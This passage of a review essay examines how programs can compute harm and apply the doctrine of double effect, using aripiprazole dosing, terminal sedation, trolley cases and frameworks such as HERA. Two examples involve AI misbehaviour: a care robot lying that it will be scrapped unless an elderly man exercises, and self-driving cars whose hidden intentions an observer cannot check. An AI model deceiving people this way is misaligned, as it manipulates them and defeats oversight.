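Penalising variance is a more familiar way to make a program cautious, but it is different from avoiding harm. Richens and colleagues show this with an investment example. Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever weight it puts on variance, and at high weights it cancels the investment. It penalises market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade when λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so a small penalty on harm provides little protection.

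Three further theorems generalise the point. In them, an action is *strictly harmful* if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective fails their test if following it can lead to a strictly harmful action.

Theorem 2 states that, for any positive λ, maximising harm-penalised utility never fails. This follows almost immediately, because an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would have scored higher.

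In Theorem 3, Richens and colleagues prove that the relation between treatments and outcomes could always change so that maximising the patient's ordinary utility becomes strictly harmful. They construct a case in which the default and another treatment have equal expected utility, but the other treatment sometimes harms the patient. A utility maximiser is indifferent between the two, so it may choose the harmful one. The result is narrower than it sounds, because a utility maximiser always chooses a treatment with the highest expected utility, and that choice can be strictly harmful only when there is an exact tie. A rule that broke ties in favour of the default would deal with the case in the proof.

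The important result is Theorem 4, which covers every *factual objective*, meaning any score calculated from the action, the patient's circumstances and the outcome. To see the idea behind the proof, imagine two drugs, P and Q, that each have 80% survival in two towns. In the first town, everyone who dies on P would have recovered untreated, and everyone who dies on Q would have died anyway. In the second town, the reverse is true. Any factual objective gives each drug the same average score in both towns, because the treatments and outcomes are the same. Whichever drug scores higher, choosing it in both towns will cause needless harm in one of them. Retraining the program on local data does not help, because the data are the same in both towns.

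Treating a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 also fails, whether a designer builds in this rule or clinicians teach it through feedback. The program would keep avoiding treatment 2 even in a town where it had become the less harmful option. Someone who prefers to express moral rules as values could instead add "would have lived untreated" to the description of the outcome. That would work, but the score would no longer depend only on what happened, and the program would need a causal model to fill in the description.

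The theorems assume a fixed default and no hidden common causes of treatment and outcome. They also require the utilities of the treatments to overlap, so that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated does not meet this condition. Theorem 4 shows that a damaging change is possible, not that one is likely. The harm-penalised score also passes the test in both towns only if somebody has supplied the right model for each. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a reply subtitled "A Counter-argument", points out that a trial can reveal how often patients recover under each treatment, but not which pairs of outcomes go together in the same patient.

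### A model of aripiprazole doses

Richens and colleagues apply the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to randomised trial data, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's score on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms. The predicted improvement is θ₁ × dose + θ₂ × *f*(dose) plus noise, where *f* is a smooth curve. On average θ₁ is 0.937 and θ₂ is −1.156, so improvement rises with the dose at first, then levels off and falls. Both numbers vary randomly around their averages, and some combinations leave a patient worse off than with no drug. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero.

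The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg at a λ of 100. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the unpenalised optimum can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

The harm was tiny to begin with. With the published parameters, their formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% means lowering the dose to roughly 16.3 mg, so patients lose 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm. This is worth doing only if λ is above about 40. Richens and colleagues defend large weights by arguing that medical interventions require a high ratio of benefit to harm, but a program with a λ of 40 would also never choose treatment 2 over no treatment.

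This is a modelling exercise, and no patient received a lower dose to test the effect. "Harm" here means only that a patient's psychotic symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The model leaves out side effects such as restlessness and weight gain, which often worry psychiatrists who lower a dose.

The same model provides an example for Theorem 4. A variance penalty also selects lower doses, because in the original model the variance rises with the dose. But Richens and colleagues calculate that if untreated patients began to vary widely and higher doses reduced this variation, the variance penalty would select a dose with a lower expected utility and a higher expected harm than the dose with the best average effect.

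### Treatment policies with a limit on harm

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) applies counterfactual harm to policies covering many kinds of patient. It discusses a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. The treatment saves women's lives without killing any who would have lived, but it saves 49% of men and kills another 21% who would have lived. Scauda and colleagues think it is very hard to say whether men should be denied the treatment, but uncontroversial that women should get it first if there is not enough for everyone.

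They therefore set a limit on total harm instead of deciding how much benefit would outweigh it. The program starts from the treatments patients now receive and looks for the changes that do the most good without exceeding the limit. Since nobody knows exactly how many people a change would harm, the program uses the highest number consistent with the recovery rates. It then ranks groups of patients by the gain from switching treatments divided by this worst-case harm.

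In one of Scauda and colleagues' numerical examples, switching the first group to its best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65%, and switching the second raises it from 55% to 95%. The first group gains more, 50 points against 40. But up to 15% of the first group could lose a success they would otherwise have had, because 15% succeed on their current treatment. At most 5% of the second group could lose one, because only 5% fail on the new treatment. Dividing each gain by the maximum share who could lose a success gives scores of 50/15 = 3.3 and 40/5 = 8, so the second group switches first. Scauda and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a patient who switches should go straight to the best treatment for her group rather than to an intermediate one. In a reanalysis of I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares several treatments, they found that accounting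 for harm can change which combinations of treatment and patient group look like poor candidates for further testing.

Under the worst-case assumption, the program doesn't need a full causal model, but it loses the distinction that motivated the approach, between treatments that make some patients worse and treatments that don't. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so the worst case for each is that all of the 20% who die would have lived without it. The program will rank the two equally unless someone adds the information that treatment 1 never makes a patient worse.

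Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study sequences of treatment decisions. Reinforcement learning normally trains a program to maximise total reward over such a sequence. In their invented example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of cases the patient would have done better at that stage on medication. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter.

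Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from each reward in proportion to the share of similar patients whom the chosen treatment would harm, then train the program on the adjusted rewards. They report that this reduced harm in simulations while keeping outcomes relatively high, and they also applied the method to data on HIV treatment. The penalty in their main analysis depends on how often a treatment harms patients, not how badly, so a mild headache and a stroke would count equally if each left the patient worse off than the alternative. They also provide a second measure that includes the size of the loss. Both measures depend on how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated. This correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so they recommend trying a range of values for it.

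### A rival definition based on causes

All these methods ask whether the patient would have been better off under another treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think this is the wrong test. On their definition, an action harms a person when two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below a *default utility*, a level she could reasonably expect.
2. There is an alternative action such that doing this instead of the alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

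They speak of *strict harm* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. They use "caused" in Halpern's technical sense, which lets us test whether an action caused an outcome by changing the action while holding selected other facts as they actually were.

This extra step is needed to handle *pre-emption*, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball strikes his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the heart attack does not count as a harm under the counterfactual comparison. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same problem can arise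 in a hospital, since a fatal overdose would not count as harmful under the counterfactual comparison if an unrelated haemorrhage was about to kill the patient.

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict with a more general version of their formula, which measures harm only along chosen causal routes. In cases of pre-emption, the modeller blocks the route by which the first cause prevents the second. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the routes can tailor the result. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) includes pre-emption among five serious objections to the account. In *Harm* (2016), Hanna defends the account against two common objections. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes revising it to give priority to the alternatives relevant to the situation.

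The other well-known objection is that failing to benefit someone is not the same as harming them. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer this by making "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by setting the default utility at that of having no clubs. Beckers and colleagues also use the same causal model with different defaults to explain why leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

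### Where the two definitions disagree

Harm measured against a default action can differ from harm measured against a default utility. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed her, though by accident. But Beckers and colleagues point out that if following the guidelines is the default action, Richens's formula gives zero harm, because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the natural baseline in this case is no treatment. That answers the objection, but the person asking about harm has to know which comparison to request.

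Richens and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the rival definition. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. Yet the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded.

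The two treatments are also a problem for the causal definition. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the follow-up by the same team, measures the amount of harm. Richens and colleagues note that treatment 1 has a harm above zero on this measure, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. In their model, if the default utility is that of survival, 20 of every 100 patients die on each treatment, and exactly 16 of those 20 would have lived on the other. Each treatment therefore harms 16 patients in every 100, and the difference in harm between them disappears. Beckers and colleagues could restore it by leaving the other treatment out of the model, since they accept that reasonable people can disagree about which alternatives to include, but a program comparing several treatments can hardly leave them out.

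The counterfactual formula is also easier for software to compute. The causal definition requires a search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Beckers and colleagues expect real models to be small enough for this not to matter. The aripiprazole model is small, but its doses and outcomes vary continuously, so a program could not check every possibility. The counterfactual formula seems better suited to recommending treatments, and the causal definition to reviewing a single death, where there are few alternatives and pre-emption is a real possibility.

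### The lethal dose

Neither definition produces a ban on killing. Compared with present care, the lethal dose gives the woman with cancer a benefit of 20 points and no harm. The penalty is therefore zero and does not change the recommendation on the shift where nobody can sedate. If sedation is available and is the default, the lethal dose has an expected harm of 38, because 95% of patients would have gained 40 points more from sedation than from the lethal dose.

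Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain disagree about the default utility. That is true of some disputes, but it does not help in this case. The only alternative to the lethal dose has a lower value, so the lethal dose cannot be a strict harm, whatever the default is. An opponent of euthanasia would have to dispute these values or argue that killing the patient is wrong even if it does not harm her.

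Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case. Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. In a second case, Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2. The two cases have the same causal model, but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the second. Richens and colleagues get this result by measuring the total harm of the shooting, which takes into account the torture it prevented, but only the direct harm of the theft. They use total harm for the shooting because Alice fired to prevent the torture. Someone therefore has to find out what Alice intended before choosing the right measure.

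## The view that double effect can be written as rules a program checks

Most people who object to the lethal dose do so because the doctor would be killing the patient in order to end her pain. Neither expected utility nor counterfactual harm captures that objection, but it is central to the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine is also stated as a short list of conditions, which makes it look easier to program than most moral philosophy. A program that checked each condition could reject an option that broke one, however well the option scored, and show the doctor which condition it broke.

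### Four conditions

Historians usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. He answered that one act can have two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that it can be lawful if the defender intends only the first and uses no more force than the defence requires. Later Catholic theologians turned this into a general test, and the French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury gave it roughly its modern form in the nineteenth century.

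Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect must meet to be permissible:

1. *Nature of the act.* The act itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. *Means and end.* The bad effect is not the means by which the agent reaches the good effect.
3. *Right intention.* The agent intends only the good effect, and the bad effect is at most an unintended side effect.
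4. *Proportionality.* The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad effect.

Many Catholic statements of the last condition require a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm, which sounds stricter than requiring the good to equal the harm. Programmers have had to express this condition as a number, and they have chosen different numbers.

Proponents of this view usually test their programs on the runaway trolley, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In one version, the trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept switching and reject pushing, although both sacrifice one life for five. The doctrine gives the same verdicts, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five, while the man pushed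 off the bridge saves them by blocking the trolley. This agreement is evidence of how people judge, not proof that the doctrine is right, but it gives programmers answers to check their output against.

### A logic with an operator for intention

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine's conditions in a logic that represents what is true at each time. It also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. For example, the formula I(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ be true.

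Intention needs its own operator because ordinary logic lets a program replace one name for a thing with another. The doctor whose pharmacy mislabelled a syringe intends to inject its contents, which are a tenfold overdose. With ordinary logic, a program could falsely conclude that she intends to inject a tenfold overdose, but the intention operator blocks that inference.

An action passes the test if it meets four conditions, up to a time horizon *H* that the user chooses:

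- F1: The action is not forbidden. Somebody has to supply the prohibitions.
- F2: The action's net utility is above a positive threshold γ (gamma). The program adds the values of the states that the action starts, subtracts the values of the states that it ends, and sums the result over every moment up to *H*.
- F3: The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect. The intended good effect has to be large enough to satisfy F2 without help from other good effects.
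- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

The ban on bad intentions in F3 is weaker than it looks, because an agent passes whenever the program fails to prove that the agent has a bad intention. A doctor who says nothing about wanting the patient dead therefore meets that part of the condition.

To apply F4, the program must test whether the bad effect is a means to a good one. It deletes every background statement that mentions the people and objects involved in the bad effect, then works out again what happens. If a later good effect no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of someone throwing a stone at a window. Without the stone, the window does not break, so the throw was a means to breaking it. They admit that the test makes less intuitive sense when the two effects share an object, as when someone hits the window with a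 bat, because deleting everything in the first effect also deletes the window.

That is a serious weakness in medicine, where the good and bad effects usually fall on the same patient. Suppose sedation leaves a patient free of pain but also kills her. If the program deletes every statement that mentions the patient, it also deletes the statement that she is free of pain. It would then count her death as a means to any relief it records after the death, even if the drug had relieved her pain hours earlier. The problem does not arise in trolley cases, because the person who dies and the people who live are different people.

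### Two simulated trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both trolley cases with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death had a value of −1 and the threshold γ was 0.5, so one death instead of two was a large enough gain. In the first simulation, the agent could switch the trolley towards a third person on the side track, and in the second, the agent could push the third person in front of the trolley.

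Both actions passed F1, F2 and F3, and only pushing failed F4. If the program deletes the person on the side track, the two on the main track still survive. If it deletes the person the agent pushed, nothing stops the trolley and the two die.

The background facts took 39 formulas for switching and 38 for pushing. Simulating the events took 1.1 seconds for switching and 0.8 for pushing. Checking F1 and F3 took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 for pushing. A doctor could wait that long, but a real patient's record would need far more than 39 formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems, since no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive.

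The agent's good intention came from a rule, not from evidence about the agent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord entered an obligation to save the two people, and under their rules an agent who believes in an obligation and knows that it applies intends to fulfil it. Under the same rule in a hospital, every doctor who recognised the duty to relieve pain would count as intending to relieve it, including the doctor who sedates hoping for the 5%.

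### The missing condition, risk and access to intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a fifth condition but leave it out of the program. It requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation and not have to act, which they explain as the action being unavoidable. Checking it would require reasoning about situations that did not occur, which they postpone as too difficult. The omission matters because this condition is closest to Aquinas's rule against unnecessary force. F2 weighs the good and bad effects of one action without considering the alternatives, so a heavy dose of sedative can pass even if a lighter one would relieve the pain just as well.

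The program also cannot handle uncertainty. It treats an effect as either following from the background facts or not, so it cannot represent a 5% risk of early death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said in 2017 that they were working on a version with probabilities.

A harder problem is finding out what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars with the same utilities and the same available actions. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other complies with the doctrine, but an observer could not tell them apart. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a checker needs access to a system's intentions at all times. It cannot verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, even by querying the system about its intentions, because it could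 not check the answer.

In the sedation case the agent is the doctor, and a decision-support system has even less access to her intentions than an engineer has to a car's software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions can't be inferred from utilities alone, since most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it. Other researchers try to compute intentions from preferences, beliefs and a causal model.

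### Other tests for means and intention

Few people have built programs of this kind. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computing, and its tables list only three frameworks that apply double effect. The designs differ mainly in how they identify what counts as a means and where they get intentions.

*The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) proposes a model with actions, causes, intentions and utilities, in which an action is permissible if a certain logical formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a software library that implements this approach. The programmer writes a structural causal model in which every variable is true or false, assigns a value to each action and consequence,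 and lists by hand what the agent intends by each action. One effect is a means to another if switching off the first, while leaving the other equations unchanged, would also switch off the second. This avoids the problem of the shared patient because the program removes only the patient's death, not the patient.

In one of HERA's test cases, a care robot tells an elderly man that its owners will scrap it unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he exercises and becomes healthier. HERA forbids the lie because the man's false belief is a bad effect and his better health depends on it. The robot that runs HERA can state this reason aloud, whereas a program that just subtracted points for lying could only report a low score.

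HERA's result in another case is harder to accept. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save the other three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. HERA permits this because he would have drowned anyway if the boat had sunk, so throwing him overboard does not count as the cause of his death. The same reasoning could permit the lethal dose. The woman with cancer will die in about ten days even without the injection, so if the programmer's variable is "dies this month", the injection does not count as the cause of her death, and the program has no death to weigh against the relief. The injection does count as the cause if the variable is "dies within a day".

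HERA also has difficulty assessing inaction. In its models, refraining from action has no direct consequences. Lindner and colleagues list double effect as not applicable to refraining in their table of verdicts, although they call refraining permissible at one point in the text. A program that compares treatments has to be able to assess the option of leaving present care unchanged.

Berreby and colleagues trace causes forward through the events that actually happen and do not ask what would have happened otherwise. An injection that kills a dying patient therefore counts as the cause of her death even though her disease would have killed her later. An event is undesirable if it ends a state that somebody has a right to, such as being alive. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that then brings about a desirable event or prevents another undesirable one. The program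 checks proportionality by counting the people affected.

They merge the condition on means with the condition on intention, because they hold that using something as a means is equivalent to intending it. The programmer therefore doesn't have to enter intentions. But an agent can also intend a harm as an end. The doctor who sedates for the sake of the 5% does not use the patient's death as a means, so this program would not flag the doctor's plan.

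The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote an earlier program in 2007. Berreby and colleagues object that its rules already label each killing as intentional or unintentional, so the programmer has made the moral judgement before the program runs and must make it again for every new case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that Pereira and Saptawijaya later used counterfactuals to identify means, treating a harm as a means if the good effect would not have occurred without it. This test is close to HERA's, and it lets the program work out part of what the programmer had to label in the 2007 version.

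These tests mostly judge one action at a time, but a treatment usually consists of many steps. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the doctrine to whole plans. The plan's goals stand in for intentions. At least one goal must be good, and none may be bad. To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes the harm from the effects of some of the steps and checks whether the plan still reaches its goals.

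The difficult part is choosing which steps to change. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, the room stays lit unless the program deletes the light from both. But if someone presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light as it was, so the program has to delete just one. It may therefore need to try every combination of steps, and a plan with 20 doses of a sedative has more than a million combinations. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone identifies it, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every long plan.

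### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake their team made with Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. The team was programming a smart home and wanted it to turn on the lights and start an evacuation if there was a fire at night.

In the model, turning on the lights let people see, so they could leave the house and be safe. Safety had a value of 10, and the lights being on had a value of −1 because they use electricity. Juno ruled out the evacuation because a bad effect (the lights being on) was a means to a good one (people being safe). The rule about means applies regardless of the size of either effect.

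Dennis and Fisher blame the rule about means, but the intentions they entered by hand cause a second violation. The model lists "lights on" as the intended consequence of turning on the lights. That is a natural entry, but "lights on" has a value of −1, so it counts as an intended bad effect, which the doctrine also forbids. If a programmer changed only the rule about means, the house would still not evacuate.

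The Juno team could not agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the wasted electricity would be a side effect that helps nobody escape. This removes both violations.

They recommend checking specific scenarios as well as having the people affected approve the values and rules in advance, because each entry can look reasonable even when the combination does not. For example, one check is whether the house always evacuates when there is a fire, by day or by night. A hospital could similarly check that its program always permits titrated sedation for a dying patient whose pain nothing else controls.

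### Several principles judging one dilemma

A designer might try to catch such mistakes by running several moral theories side by side. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) does this with a utilitarian theory, a deontological theory and double effect. Under its deontological theory, whether a decision is acceptable depends only on whether the designer has labelled it good, neutral or bad. Its version of double effect leaves out intention, on the assumption that the machine never wishes for harm.

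They applied all three to the man on the bridge and to a military drone. The drone has orders to destroy a launcher that threatens an ammunition factory, but a missile is already heading for a shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, or carry on to the launcher and let the civilians come to harm.

| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
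| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do not push him | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone blocks the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone attacks the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how effects are compared |

Double effect rejects both options on the bridge. It rejects doing nothing because five deaths are out of proportion to one man's survival. HERA's verdict table gives no verdict on doing nothing, so two programs meant to apply the same doctrine treat inaction differently. In the drone case, the doctrine forbids the drone from blocking the missile because the loss of the drone is both a bad effect and the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues recognise that this forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

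The verdict on attacking the launcher depends on how the rules test proportionality. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. The attack passes if each bad effect must be proportionate to at least one good effect. If instead each good effect must have a bad effect that is proportionate to it, the attack fails, because no harm in the list is small enough to be proportionate to saving the drone. The second test seems wrong, since adding a minor benefit to an option can make it fail.

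Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single theory is enough, but they do not settle how to combine the theories' verdicts. The designers of HERA suggest that when principles disagree, a robot can signal its uncertainty and ask people what they think is right. That would suit a decision-support system, because a person makes the decision anyway.

### The facts that sedation requires

Applying HERA's version of the rules to the sedation case requires someone to divide each option's value among its effects. Suppose that, compared with present care, pain relief is worth 80, lowered consciousness −20 and death within a day −40. Added to present care's value of 20, these figures reproduce the invented values used earlier, which were 80 for sedation without an early death (20 + 80 − 20) and 40 for sedation with one. HERA cannot take a probability for an early death, but a programmer could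 enter "exposed to a 5% risk of early death" as a separate effect, worth 0.05 × −40 = −2.

| Condition | What a person must enter | Titrated sedation | Lethal dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Whether each act is good, indifferent or bad in itself | Passes if indifferent | Passes if indifferent, fails if bad |
| Right intention | Every effect, its value, and whether the doctor intends it | Depends on lowered consciousness | Fails if the doctor lists the death |
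| Means and end | An equation for every effect | Depends on lowered consciousness | Fails if the pain ends because she dies |
| Proportionality | The size of each value, the risk of early death and the threshold | 80 − 20 − 2 = 58, passes | 80 − 20 − 40 = 20, passes |

Under the condition on means, the program rejects the lethal dose on the shift where nobody can sedate, even though the dose scores 20 points more than present care. Opponents of killing could not get this result from expected utility. Nobody has to settle exactly how bad an early death would be for her, because any negative value is enough for the program to reject the dose.

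Titrated sedation, however, has the same problem as the smart home. The doctor lowers the patient's consciousness to relieve her pain. If lowered consciousness has a value of −20, it is an intended bad effect and a means to a good one, and the program forbids sedation. If the programmer instead gives it a value of zero and reduces the value of relief from 80 to 60, the program permits sedation. The total is 58 in both cases, so an expected-utility program would give the same answer for both.

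Dennis and Fisher's remedy works here too, but it can also make the program permit the lethal dose. The programmer can treat lowered consciousness as neutral and attach the −20 to a further consequence that does nothing to relieve her pain, such as losing hours with her family. But if the programmer also treats death as neutral and attaches the −40 to "loses nine days of life", the lost days become merely a side effect of the death that ends her pain. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating a means from the harm that comes with it the closeness problem, and the four conditions do not solve it. A hospital could prevent this result by entering the lethal dose as bad in itself, but that entry would then forbid the dose regardless of the conditions on means and intention.

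A hospital committee could agree once on the equations and values for each treatment and test them on standard cases. For each patient, the doctor would then enter only that patient's risk and the purpose of the treatment, though a typed purpose is weak evidence of what the doctor intends.

The point at which the doctor plans to stop raising the dose is better evidence of intention. "Raise the dose until she is comfortable" and "raise the dose until her breathing stops" have different goals, so a program that identifies intentions from a plan's goals can distinguish them without data on what the doctor hopes for. It would approve the doctor who hopes for the 5% but plans to stop when the patient is comfortable.

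## The view that intention can be computed from beliefs, preferences and a causal model

Most programs that check double effect take the agent's intended effects as input, either from a list the programmer writes by hand or from the goals of a plan. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers think a program can instead calculate intentions from what the agent believes about causes, how much the agent values each outcome, and which act the agent chose.

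They share the idea that an agent intends an effect if the agent acted in order to bring it about. They test for this by changing the causal model so that the act makes no difference to the effect, then working out whether the agent would still choose the act. A good doctor would have no reason to sedate the patient if her pain were going to stop anyway, so the doctor intends the relief. If the unlucky 5% were going to die early anyway, the doctor would still want to sedate, so the doctor does not intend the early death.

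### Inferring intentions from choices

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) try to explain how people judge trolley cases. They represent each case as an influence diagram, a causal diagram with nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and the things the agent values.

1. Find the policy, meaning the set of decisions, that gives the agent the highest expected utility.
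2. Find the best outcome the agent can foresee from that policy.
3. Remove nodes from the diagram and find the best policy again. The agent intends the smallest set of foreseen effects whose removal changes the policy.

Suppose an agent values each life at 1 and diverts a trolley from five people to one man. The agent would have no reason to throw the switch if the main track were empty, but would still throw it if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect.

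The calculation covers whole plans as well as single acts. In one case, the first switch sends the trolley towards five people, and a second switch can divert it to an empty track. An agent who throws the first switch while planning to throw the second does not intend to harm the five. The same is true of a doctor who starts an infusion that would be dangerous if left unadjusted, but who plans to adjust it.

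An observer seldom knows what an agent values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program generates many imaginary agents, some benevolent and some who want people dead. It discards those who would have acted differently from the real agent and checks what the rest intended.

The experiment varied how many people were on the tracks, where they were and who they were. In one version, the agent diverts the trolley from one stranger to two. Participants rated this highly impermissible and inferred that the agent meant to kill the two. When the one person was the agent's brother, participants found the same choice permissible and did not infer an intention to kill. The model explains the difference because a benevolent agent would rarely sacrifice two strangers to save one, but might do so to save a brother.

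Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared three formulas for predicting how permissible people would find an act. One uses the probability that the agent intended harm, another uses the number of lives saved and lost, and the third uses a weighted mixture of the two. With their parameters, the intention-only formula gives a permissibility of 0.80 if the probability of intended harm is 10%, and about 0.01 if it is 90%. The lives-only formula gives 0.77 for killing one to save five, whatever the agent intended. These formulas describe how people judge, so a good fit would not show that people are right to give intentions that much weight.

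### Intention and blame in a structural causal model

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) moved the idea into structural causal models and defined intention in two stages. An agent intends to *affect* a set of variables if some alternative act would be at least as good for the agent as the actual act, were those variables fixed at the values the actual act gives them. No smaller set of variables may be enough to meet this condition. Such an agent also intends to *bring about* a particular value of the variables if it is the best of the values the agent considers possible.

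The example of a surgeon removing part of a cancerous lung shows why the second stage is necessary. The surgeon operates to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, we cannot determine from the first stage alone whether the surgeon intended the death or hoped to prevent it.

The result also depends on which alternatives the program compares the action with. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Similarly, a doctor who chooses standard titration intends to relieve pain if the alternative is current care, but intends only the additional relief if the alternative is lighter sedation.

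Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of blameworthiness separately. It starts from how much the act raised the probability of the harm, compared with an alternative, and falls if the alternative would have been costly:

```
blame = increase in probability × (N - extra cost of the alternative) / N
```

The extra cost is zero if the alternative was no more costly than the act. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. The discount accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him much.

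Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug warning, and recommend using the probability of harm that the doctor should have assigned. For the doctor who gave standard titration without reading that the patient had a breathing disorder, the probability of an early death is 30%, compared with zero under lighter sedation. If lighter sedation was just as easy to give, the degree of blame for an early death is 0.30. If it would have kept the doctor at the bedside all night, and we assign that burden an invented value of 20 points, blame falls to 0.30 × 80/100 = 0.24 with N at 100. With N at 1,000, it is 0.294.

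The full definition, however, uses the alternative that gives the highest degree of blame. Present care also carried no risk of early death and would have required no effort from the doctor, so the figure returns to 0.30. In effect, the doctor is to blame for not leaving the patient in pain. The modeller can avoid this by counting the patient's pain as a cost of present care. If that cost is 60 points, blame relative to present care is 0.30 × 40/100 = 0.12, and the overall figure is 0.24 again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of cost variables depends partly on the modeller.

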